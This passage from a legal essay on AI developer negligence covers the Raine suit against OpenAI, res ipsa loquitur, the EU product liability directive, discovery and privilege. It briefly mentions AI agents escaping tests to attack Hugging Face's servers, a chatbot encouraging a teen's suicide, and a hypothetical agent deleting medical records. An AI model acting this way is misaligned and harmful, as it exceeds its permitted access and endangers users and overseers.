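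Both accounts could be true, because a model can pass a test that measures the wrong thing. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, argues that this happened. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a test of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but each test item apparently consisted of one prompt and one answer. In August 2025 OpenAI published results from a test with longer conversations, on which GPT-4o scored 73.5%.

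OpenAI can present the perfect score as evidence of care. The parents can reply that the company built a product for long conversations and tested it on isolated questions. I think the parents have the better argument on whether the test was adequate, but that isn't enough to establish breach. They would also have to show that it was reasonable to expect OpenAI to test longer conversations in May 2024, when it released the model. A score of 73.5% does not mean that the safeguards failed in 26.5% of ordinary conversations about self-harm, because testers may choose difficult examples.

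The lower score appeared about four months after Adam's death, so its publication could not have warned OpenAI. On August 26, 2025, the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that it had learned this "over time". It is unclear from the complaint whether OpenAI found the weakness before or after it released GPT-4o. Even a discovery after the release could help the parents if it came before April 2025, because OpenAI could still have changed the safeguards while Adam was using ChatGPT.

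Some of the other evidence about testing is weaker than it looks. The complaint quotes an employee as saying "We basically failed at the process" and reports that the company's preparedness team felt squeezed for time. But that team evaluates catastrophic risks, so more time for its work might not have revealed anything about conversations with a suicidal teenager.

The complaint also identifies precautions, which the parents need to address the burden side of Hand's test. Guidelines in use from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests, including requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with instructions to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and not quit the conversation. The parents can argue that refusal was plainly feasible, since OpenAI had required it for almost two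 years. OpenAI could answer that abruptly refusing to talk to someone in crisis may be more dangerous. The old rule, as quoted in the complaint, also seems narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the parents' lawyers describe.

Another possible precaution was to act on warnings that OpenAI's software was already producing. According to the complaint, its moderation system flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Because the system was already running, the added burden would have come mostly from responding to its alerts, including false alarms. OpenAI's records of how often the system was wrong could therefore matter as much as its tests of GPT-4o.

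OpenAI's November 2025 court filing focuses on causation. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the company said Adam had shown signs of suicide risk for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Either side could use that number on breach, because it is evidence both that a safeguard was working and that the chatbot repeated the same response many times while the danger continued.

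No jury has yet resolved these arguments. In February 2026 a California court ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI be coordinated, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. Four of eight cases described in the motion for coordination include negligence per se theories, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 1, 2026. The parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a service, the product liability claims could fail,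 but the negligence claims would still have to be decided.

### Releasing a model with a risk that nobody can remove

So far the plaintiff has been able to name a missing safeguard. Suppose instead that the clinic's developer had tried every known safeguard, that the agent still destroyed important records once in a million tasks, and that the developer knew this when it released the agent. The family's only remaining argument would be that the developer should not have released it.

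Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law deals adequately with this situation. Courts usually ask whether the defendant omitted a specific precaution, and are less willing to ask whether it should have undertaken the activity at all. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a developer could take every available precaution, release the model anyway and owe the victims nothing. Under the strict liability that Weil favours, the developer would pay for the harm, so it would have a reason to hold back a model whose risks exceeded its expected profits.

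Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main source of liability for both developing and releasing models, and treats a manufacturer's decision to sell as something a court can examine. One of his main reasons is that negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model would earn its developer $50 million, give everyone else benefits worth $300 million and cause $100 million of unavoidable harm. Releasing it would do more good than harm overall, but a strictly liable developer would lose $50 million by releasing it, so it would keep the model off the market. A jury applying the negligence standard could find the release reasonable. The injured people would then bear their own losses, which is a serious drawback of his approach.

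If the benefits to everyone else were only $20 million, the release would do more harm than good and would be negligent under Hand's reasoning. Weil objects that courts may never make this comparison. Jurors can judge a confirmation step from a few figures, but it is much harder to weigh a general-purpose model's benefits to millions of users against its harms.

Older cases about drivers with epilepsy suggest that courts can sometimes examine the decision to act. A driver cannot stop a seizure once it begins, but may be negligent for choosing to drive while knowing that one is likely. In *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971), a California appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a driver whose seizure caused a crash, and upheld a verdict for him under ordinary negligence rules. He had taken his medication and gone years without a seizure. A driver who had had a seizure the previous week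 would have had a much weaker defence.

A developer can also usually limit or delay a release instead of cancelling it. The clinic's developer could have offered the agent first to customers with reliable backups, withheld it from medical users, or waited six months while engineers looked for a fix. A jury can consider the burden of each specific precaution, so the family could often avoid asking whether the agent should exist. Weil's objection is strongest when none of these options would have reduced the risk much. The family would then need evidence of the agent's total benefits as well as its dangers, and a developer's safety tests usually measure only the dangers.

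## Res ipsa loquitur and inference from the accident itself

The arguments so far require the plaintiff to name something the developer should have done differently, but courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone. In *Byrne v. Boadle*, an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from the defendant's warehouse and injured a passer-by, who had no evidence of how it happened. The defendant argued that the claim failed without such evidence. Chief Baron Pollock disagreed, writing that in certain cases "the mere fact of the accident having occurred is evidence of negligence".

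Pollock used the Latin phrase *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", which became the doctrine's name. According to Casey's *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019), almost every US state recognises the doctrine, though South Carolina does not.

The family of the patient who died after the clinic's agent deleted her allergy records could try the same argument. They would say that agents do not normally delete medical records, so the developer must have been careless. If the court accepted this, the family could reach the jury on breach without a test report. They would not have to prove foreseeability separately, because carelessness already implies a risk that a reasonable developer would have anticipated.

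### Two versions of the rule

Under the older version, the plaintiff must show that such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence, and that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused this one. Ramakrishnan cites section 328D of the second Restatement of Torts for the control requirement, but the section's wording is looser. As Casey points out, it requires only that the evidence has "sufficiently eliminated" other people's conduct as the cause, and exclusive control is only the simplest way to show this. William Prosser, the law professor who led the drafting of that Restatement, called the control requirement "misleading and pernicious". For example, if a car's axle suddenly breaks, the driver controlled the car, but the accident suggests carelessness by the company that supplied the car.

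Section 17 of the third Restatement, which has no control requirement, lets a factfinder infer negligence when accidents of this type ordinarily result from negligence by a class of actors that includes the defendant. For the broken axle, that class is car suppliers. The clinic patient's family would argue that AI developers are the class for deleted records.

In most states, the doctrine permits the jury to infer negligence. The family would meet their burden of production on breach, but the jury could still find for the developer. A few states instead presume negligence unless the defendant rebuts it. A court could also shift the burden of persuasion, so that the developer has to prove it was careful. The family would then win if jurors found the evidence evenly balanced, whereas they would lose with only a permitted inference.

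### How likely negligence is after an accident

Suppose developers release 1,000 models, 100 of them negligently. A certain kind of accident follows 1% of the careful releases and 20% of the negligent ones, so it happens after 9 careful releases and 20 negligent ones. If jurors know only that such an accident happened, the probability of negligence is 20 out of 29, or about 69%. If the accident followed only 5% of the negligent releases, the probability would be 5 out of 14, or about 36%, and the plaintiff would lose.

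If *p* is the share of releases that are negligent, and the accident is *r* times as likely after a negligent release as after a careful one, then the probability that a release was negligent, given that the accident followed it, is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

| Share of releases that are negligent | Accident 5 times likelier after negligence | Accident 20 times likelier after negligence |
|---|---|---|
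| 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 40% | 77% | 93% |

The probability that an accident resulted from a negligent release depends on how often such accidents follow careful releases, how often they follow negligent ones, and how common negligent releases are. If an accident follows 1 in 10,000 careful releases and 2 in 10,000 negligent ones, and 10% of releases are negligent, the probability of negligence given the accident is about 18%.

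Engineers could help estimate the ratio by running the same agent with and without a reasonable precaution and counting the accidents. In the experiment imagined earlier, a confirmation step cut deletions from ten to two in 10,000 tasks, a ratio of 5. Nobody yet has such ratios for careful and careless AI developers in general. The share of negligent releases is even harder to estimate, because someone would first have to judge many releases. Courts do not demand these figures and usually rely on common experience, but most jurors know much less about AI agents than about falling barrels.

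A loss is also weaker evidence of negligence when an agent has more users, because they run more tasks. Suppose an agent destroys important records once in a million tasks if its developer was careful, and 20 times in a million if not. After 1,000 tasks, at least one loss is about 20 times as likely with the careless developer. After a million tasks, at least one loss is 63% likely with the careful developer and almost certain with the careless one, so it is only about 1.6 times as likely with the careless developer. If 10% of releases are negligent, learning that a loss occurred during those million tasks raises the probability of negligence only to 15%.

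A jury would learn much more from the total number of losses. With these rates, one loss in a million tasks would suggest a careful developer and 20 would suggest a careless one. The developer's logs of ordinary use could therefore be more informative than the accident itself.

### Applying the doctrine to AI models

In the clinic's case, several parties had some control. The clinic chose the agent's permissions, wrote the instruction and relied on a backup that failed. Another company may have built the agent on the developer's model. The family would therefore probably lose under a strict control requirement. Under section 17, they would have to show that such deletions ordinarily result from carelessness by developers rather than clinics. Logs showing that the clinic gave an ordinary instruction and kept the default permissions would help. Ramakrishnan also prefers section 17, because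 control does little to distinguish AI accidents that suggest developer negligence from those that do not.

Every language model sometimes makes false statements, even one developed with reasonable care, so a single false statement is weak evidence that the developer was careless. Rane adds that when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even the people who created its AI probably cannot find out exactly what went wrong. Res ipsa loquitur can still apply when the cause of an accident is a mystery, as the California Supreme Court said in *Fowler v. Seaton* (1964). But the developers' inability to explain the accident weakens one of the usual reasons for the doctrine, that the defendant can explain the accident more easily than the plaintiff.

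Changes made after release also make res ipsa loquitur harder to apply. If the developer published the model for download, someone else may have retrained it or removed its safeguards, and the family would need evidence that this did not cause the deletion. The doctrine fits better when the model runs only on the developer's servers, although customers can still add their own instructions and tools.

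Res ipsa is a poor fit for the hospital case, in which a criminal uses a model to disable a network. Such attacks happened long before AI models could help with them, so the attack alone does not suggest that a developer was careless.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is much closer to *Byrne*, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own tests, with its own instructions and no customer involved. The remaining question is whether escapes from tests ordinarily result from negligence. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed incidents of their own, which could mean either that several developers were careless or that such escapes happen despite reasonable care.

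### Casey's "Robot Ipsa Loquitur"

Casey applies the doctrine mainly to self-driving cars. In December 2017, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, was driving itself through San Francisco at 12 miles an hour. It began to change lanes, then returned to its original lane and hit Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently.

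Many scholars expected such cases to overwhelm negligence law, because a plaintiff would have to find the mistake in millions of lines of software. Casey replies that the plaintiff doesn't need to find it, because a court can infer carelessness from what happened around the car, as Pollock did from what happened outside the warehouse. The car's cameras, radar and other sensors record those events. Courts have applied the doctrine to complex machines before, including an airliner's autopilot in *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968).

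Casey cites at least 120 autonomous-vehicle accidents that companies reported to California between 2014 and September 2018. In 86 of them, the car was driving itself. The authorities assigned fault every time without examining the software, and blamed the automated system in only two of the 86. If the records did not reveal the cause, Casey would let an injured pedestrian or cyclist reach the jury unless their own negligence was solely responsible. The manufacturer would then have a strong incentive to produce any evidence that cleared it.

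These accidents show that detailed logs can resolve disputes about who caused a crash. They are weaker support for inferring that a manufacturer was negligent, since the logs mostly cleared the cars and, as Casey acknowledges, none of the accidents involved a formal use of res ipsa. A bad lane change also doesn't by itself show that the company was careless. Casey largely avoids this problem by treating the manufacturer as legally responsible for the driving, so the question is how the car drove.

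That approach is harder to extend to the clinic's agent. The log would record the instruction, the steps the agent took and the deletion, but office agents have no equivalent of a traffic code. Jurors who know that a driver must check before changing lanes don't know how often a carefully tested agent misreads an instruction.

Casey also warns against judging automated drivers by human standards. In 2018, an automated Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night. The police effectively cleared Uber after watching a poor-quality video in which she seemed to step out of the shadows. But the car had other sensors that did not depend on what a human driver could see. Similarly, deleting the wrong folder might be an understandable mistake for a tired clerk, but not for software that could have checked every file in seconds.

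### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes letting a plaintiff reach the jury on breach by proving that an AI model clearly malfunctioned, without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness. His reason is that even when such evidence exists, finding it costs money and the result is uncertain. This reduces the settlements that injured people can obtain and may deter some from suing. Many states similarly let a jury infer a product defect from an obvious malfunction. In a stronger version of his proposal, the developer would have to prove that it was not negligent.

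He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers behaviour that closely resembles seriously unlawful and injurious human conduct, such as a crime or an intentional tort. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. He thinks both definitions would cover a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide, or one that confirms a user's delusion that a relative is plotting murder and so leads the user to kill that relative.

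The definitions lead to different results in other cases. A clerk who deleted medical records after misreading an instruction would be careless but probably not a criminal, so the unlawfulness definition might not help the clinic patient's family. The expectations definition probably would help them, since clinics expect an agent told to free up space to leave medical records alone. The unlawfulness definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, because breaking into another company's servers is a crime when a person does it knowingly.

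The hospital case is difficult under both. A person who knowingly wrote attack code for a criminal would be an accomplice, but one who believed the criminal was a contractor testing the hospital's backups might be innocent. Third parties may expect a model to refuse such requests, but whether that expectation is clear enough would depend partly on what the developer had promised.

Ramakrishnan argues that a clear malfunction strongly suggests that the developer was negligent, either by omitting a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or by releasing the model despite knowing of the risk. However, a careful developer may have looked for the behaviour and missed it, because a test of a few thousand tasks can easily miss a rare failure. The inference is therefore stronger for behaviour that a model repeats often or in predictable situations than for a single strange failure among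 millions of users.

Some scholars would object that making claims easier to prove would reveal less about what companies did. Plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness search for internal documents, and such searches have helped bring about recalls in the car industry. Ramakrishnan accepts that these searches are beneficial, but thinks it unfair to place the burden on an injured person who very probably has a good claim. He adds that plaintiffs would still look for damaging documents because these can increase punitive damages. The suits against OpenAI give this prediction some support, since the plaintiffs in many of them allege that the company rushed its safety testing, but those plaintiffs could not yet rely on his rule.

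Another objection is that the proposal amounts to strict liability under a different name. A jury that has heard how a chatbot encouraged a child's suicide may not listen closely to the developer's account of its testing. Ramakrishnan himself describes the developer's chance of escaping liability as small but meaningful.

He argues that when an accident could bankrupt the developer, even a small chance of persuading a jury that it had been careful gives it a reason to be careful. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in one of two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under the malfunction doctrine, choosing the safer release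 would improve its chance of persuading the jury.

The rule would also help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert willing to testify against a major developer. But if the developer's experts testify that its testing was reasonable, a plaintiff with no expert may reach the jury and still lose.

### When there is specific evidence

A detailed test report can make res ipsa unnecessary. If the clinic patient's family have a report of similar deletions and an email in which a manager rejected a cheap confirmation step, they can argue breach directly. Some courts will not let a plaintiff rely on the doctrine after fully explaining the accident, because there is nothing left to infer. A partial explanation is less likely to rule out the doctrine, so the family could present the report and still ask the jury to infer carelessness if the jury finds the report incomplete.

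The developer's records can also weaken the inference. Suppose 10% of all releases are negligent, but only 2% of those by developers who run a particular thorough test. If the accident is 20 times more likely after a negligent release, proof that this developer ran the test would reduce the probability of negligence from 69% to 29%. Conversely, if 40% of releases by developers who skip the test are negligent, proof that this developer skipped it would raise the probability from 69% to 93%.

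To rebut her presumption of unpredictability, Rane would also accept published analyses of a model's behaviour, with data and code that others can check. A developer with only an employee's assurance that testing was thorough would have a much weaker rebuttal.

Test results can also help the family establish the doctrine's main premise, that such losses ordinarily result from negligence. Their expert might show that agents with a confirmation step almost never destroy records, while agents without one do so regularly. If leaving out the step is careless, jurors would have a reason beyond common experience to believe the premise.

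### The EU's presumptions of defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) also lets courts draw an inference from an accident, but the inference is that the product was defective rather than that its manufacturer was negligent. The directive counts software as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Manufacturers are liable "regardless of fault" (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). A developer could therefore lose even if it had been careful, so a finding of defect would not prove negligence. Injured people can still bring negligence claims under national law.

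Suppose the clinic is in an EU country. If the family present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would be useful with thousands of test transcripts.

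The court must presume that the agent was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The agent did not comply with a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of injury.
- An "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.
- Proving a defect is excessively difficult, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and the family show that a defect is likely.

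If the agent was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume causation. The rule on technical complexity can apply to causation too. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption about obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal. The presumption about complexity still requires the family to show that a defect is likely. In a US civil case, that would normally be enough to prove the defect anyway, so the presumption would add little. It helps more in countries such as Germany, where a civil court ordinarily requires more than a likelihood.

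Some of these ideas predate the directive. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Boston Scientific* (2015) that pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. By the same reasoning, tests showing that an agent deletes records unusually often might help prove a defect even if nobody can explain the deletion at the clinic.

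The European Union's rules are also simpler than res ipsa when several parties are involved. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer. A third party's contribution to the injury does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so in the hospital case the developer of a defective model could not pay less because a criminal also contributed.

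However, the directive compensates only people, not companies, and excludes data used for professional purposes, so the clinic could not recover the cost of its lost records, though the patient's family could claim for her death. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer has a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. It may be harder to establish than reasonable care, because a little-known test could have revealed the defect even if a reasonable developer would not have used it.

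The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Member states have until December 9 to change their national laws, and some will probably be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only about a third had published draft bills as of June 2026, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* described many as making no progress. A delay could affect injured people because they generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company.

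The presumption about undisclosed evidence will not help the clinic patient's family if the developer never tested its agent, because a developer must disclose only evidence it has. The family would then have to rely on the malfunction itself or on technical complexity, unless a mandatory safety rule had required the test.

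## Obtaining a developer's records and admitting them

Plaintiffs in the United States get a company's records mainly through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can require the other to hand over documents, answer written questions and testify under oath. Discovery is generally broader than disclosure under the EU's product liability directive. The family of the patient who died after the clinic's agent deleted her allergy records would ask the developer for test results, red-team reports, customer complaints, messages about the release and a working copy of the model.

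Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party obtain material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportional to the needs of the case and not privileged, even if it would not be admissible at trial. The judge decides what is proportional by weighing the cost of producing the material against its likely value, and by considering how much is at stake and which side has better access to the information. Most state courts have broadly similar rules.

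A request for every test the developer has ever run would probably fail. The family would do better to ask for tests of this agent and its predecessor that involved deleting or changing files, along with staff messages discussing the results. The family may have to wait for these records, because federal judges often postpone most discovery until they have ruled on a motion to dismiss. A complaint survives that motion only if it alleges enough facts to make the claim plausible.

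### Needing evidence to get evidence

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a circular problem that plaintiffs can face. A plaintiff often cannot justify a request for records without knowing roughly what they contain, but the developer does not have to hand them over until the plaintiff has justified the request.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's hiring software discriminates by race, age and disability. They asked for the data that Workday had used to check the software for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). The plaintiffs had pointed to a company fact sheet that mentioned statistical testing for bias, but they had no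 access to Workday's internal information to find out more. However, the district judge later wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" on discovery for seven months (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2026).

Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers usually have and plaintiffs lack: access to the model, its data, internal documents, logs of its use, technical expertise, computing power, and the software tools for running tests. Getting one of them may not be enough. Houston teachers, for example, sued over software that rated them using their students' test scores. An expert saw some of the underlying code but could not reproduce a teacher's score, because each score depended on data about all the other teachers.

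The same study argues that one kind of access can often replace another. If the developer will not release its model, a full set of test reports might show how often the agent deletes files. If there are no reports, the family's expert could test the model. Substitution works less well for proving what the company knew. Testing the agent cannot show whether a manager read a warning in March, so internal documents are the hardest evidence to replace in a negligence case.

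### The TrueAllele cases

TrueAllele is a program that assesses whether a mixed DNA sample includes a particular person's DNA. Its maker, Cybergenetics, keeps the source code secret. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties contested access to the code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court thought published descriptions of the method made access to the code unnecessary. A New Jersey appeals court disagreed in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It noted that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that an audit of a similar program's code had found a problem that nobody could have seen from a description of the program's method.

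All 24 were criminal cases, so the figure is a poor guide to negligence suits. The defendants wanted to challenge an expert's method, and Cybergenetics was not a party. In a negligence suit, the developer is the defendant and its own conduct is in dispute, so its records are more clearly relevant and easier to demand. Civil discovery is also broader than criminal discovery. The clinic patient's family would rather have test reports and emails than source code, which reveals little about how a language model behaves.

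Some civil plaintiffs have obtained nearly everything they asked for. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about software that cut the care budgets of disabled people in Idaho, the plaintiffs received the software's formula, its training data and the records for each participant. When they asked for tests of its accuracy, they learned that the state had never run any. But a court will more readily order disclosure of a state agency's fairly simple statistical formula than of a company's most valuable model.

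### A proposed test for disputes over access

Cen and colleagues suggest a three-part test for judges. A request fails at the start if the plaintiff could already prove the claim without the material, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has. The judge then compares the request with a baseline, which is the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if

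(benefit of the requested access ÷ its risk) ≥ (benefit of the baseline access ÷ its risk),

where the benefit is the plaintiff's and the risk is the developer's. Finally, the developer may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing by a neutral expert. The judge should accept the substitute only if it is equally useful as evidence and does not lower the ratio of benefit to risk.

Suppose the baseline in the clinic's case is permission to send instructions to the version of the agent that the clinic used, and that this permission is worth $100,000 to the family and exposes the developer to an expected loss of $10,000. The baseline ratio is then 10. Reports of tests involving deletions might be worth $150,000, with an expected loss of $12,000. Their ratio of 12.5 is above the baseline, so the family would get them. A full copy of the model might be worth $500,000, with an expected loss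 of $5 million. Its ratio is 0.1, so the family would not get it.

Such numbers are hard to find. Cen and colleagues measure the benefit by what the plaintiff would have to spend to obtain equivalent access. By that measure, a copy of a model that cost $200 million to train would be worth $200 million to the family, even though they would have little use for it. An internal email would have no measurable value, because nobody can recreate it.

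The baseline also suits some claims better than others. In a discrimination case, reproducing the unequal results proves much of the claim. In a negligence case, reproducing the deletion of the allergy records would not show that the developer was careless, so the baseline should also include records of what the developer tested and who saw the results. The test's last step is probably its most useful, because it requires a developer that objects to one kind of access to propose another that works.

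### Trade secrets, privacy and burden

Trade secrets are not exempt from discovery, though developers often object to producing their models and documents on that ground. Judges usually issue a protective order, which forbids the plaintiff's side from using the material outside the case and may restrict access to lawyers and experts. In the hospital case, where a criminal used a model to disable a network, an expert might have to read the red-team transcripts on a computer with no internet connection, which is sensible if the transcripts contain working attack code.

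Inspection terms can be too strict for an expert to do the job. Cybergenetics offered to let the defence in *Pickett* inspect its code at the prosecutor's office under video surveillance, with handwritten notes only and an automatic $1 million liability. The court found these terms made a meaningful review impossible.

Developers can raise a different objection to producing chat logs, which is that the logs contain other people's conversations. In their copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

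District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he rejected OpenAI's argument that she had to choose the least burdensome method. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, given the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

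A negligence plaintiff could use a similar sample to measure how often a model misbehaves. The clinic patient's family might ask for a random selection of the agent's tasks with names removed. Tasks that the developer selected with its own search terms would be less useful, because they would leave out any harmful deletion the terms did not match.

Logs belonging to a developer's business customers may be harder to get. A party must produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control" (CDF Labor Law, 2026). In May 2026 the magistrate judge in *Mobley* held that Workday did not control its customers' data on job applicants, because the customers owned that data under its contracts. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. The family in the clinic's case could get the clinic's logs from the clinic, but might have to subpoena other customers one by one to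 learn whether their agents had deleted records too.

Plaintiffs have difficulty checking a developer's objections about cost because they don't understand its systems. Cen and colleagues describe litigation over software that wrongly accused Michigan residents of unemployment fraud. The state agency proposed to produce its records by opening them one screen at a time, printing the pages and scanning the printouts. Lawyers seeking the records replied that a single database query could export them. The court held that whoever controls the data has the main responsibility for proposing how to search it.

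In a similar dispute, the publishers' lawyers accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting for two years its ability to search its training data and logs, according to The New York Times (2026), itself a plaintiff. Reviewing the material should also become cheaper. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe that AI companies leave a great many records and that AI makes it easier for lawyers to search them.

### Deleted models and logs

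A company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Until then it can usually follow its ordinary deletion schedule. The clinic's developer would probably have to start preserving evidence on the day it learned that a patient had died after its agent deleted her records.

The family's lawyer should immediately write to the developer and list what it must keep: the model, its instructions, safeguards and tool settings, the code for its tests, and the logs. Storing the model is cheap because a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it years later is more expensive because it needs specialised computers and compatible software.

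Logs are a bigger problem because there are so many of them and users may have asked the company to delete theirs. In the publishers' case, the plaintiffs learned nearly a year after suing that OpenAI had not been preserving its output logs. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). By agreement, this general duty ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

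In July 2026, News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that the newspapers accuse the company of hiding important evidence.

The penalty for losing electronic records depends on the company's state of mind. Under Rule 37(e), a federal judge can take steps to repair the harm to the other side if the company failed to take reasonable care to preserve the records and they can't be replaced. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. So if the clinic's developer carelessly deleted the only copy of its agent, the family might only be allowed to tell the jury about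 the loss.

### Tests directed by lawyers

Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection can keep test results from a plaintiff. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A plaintiff can obtain factual work product by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent, but courts almost never order disclosure of a lawyer's opinions.

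Neither protection covers the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege protects what an employee tells the company's lawyer, but not the events the employee describes. If an engineer told the lawyer that the clinic's agent had deleted files in a test, the family could not demand a record of that conversation. They could still ask the engineer, under oath, what the agent did.

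The second *Mobley* ruling of May 2026 tests this distinction. The plaintiffs sought the code, data and results from bias tests that Workday had run under its lawyers' direction. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that all of it was privileged. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she reasoned that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Disclosure could therefore have revealed how the lawyers were thinking. District Judge Rita Lin upheld the ruling in June, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that advises defendants.

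An AI developer would struggle to follow the ruling for most red-teaming, although the newsletter presents it as a roadmap for other companies. Workday let only people who needed the results for legal advice see them. In the hospital case, the March 3 report went to the head of safeguards and the product manager so that they could decide what to fix. That is a business purpose, even if a lawyer hired the testers and received a copy. A developer that also uses the results in a system card or to meet a state reporting duty has an even weaker claim.

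A developer that keeps its tests secret also can't use them to defend itself. Beeler found that Workday had not given up its privilege by mentioning its bias testing in public, because it had not relied on the results in court. If the clinic's developer told the jury that its lawyers' tests had found no unauthorised deletions, it would probably have to produce the tests.

Other judges have been less receptive. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court refused to treat a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs as privileged, since a lawyer's apparent involvement did not turn a business document into legal advice. In *AI Governance*, Favro attributes the different outcomes to how much the lawyers did. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to produce an outside security firm's report, although a law firm had directed the work, because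 the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway. An AI developer that investigates an accident to repair its model faces the same problem.

*Mobley* applied federal privilege law to federal discrimination claims. Negligence is a state-law claim, so state privilege law normally governs it, even in federal court. Beeler's ruling would therefore be persuasive authority at most.

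Some companies have asked courts for a separate privilege for self-critical analysis, which would protect candid internal safety reviews. A federal court in Washington recognised something like it for a hospital's staff reviews in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), but the privilege has had little success since. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to routine safety reviews conducted before an accident, reasoning that companies have plenty of other incentives to do them. California's position is firmer. An appeals court held in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) that the state's courts cannot create privileges that the legislature has not. A developer should assume that a plaintiff can obtain its ordinary safety reviews.

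### Proof of a warning and proof of a danger

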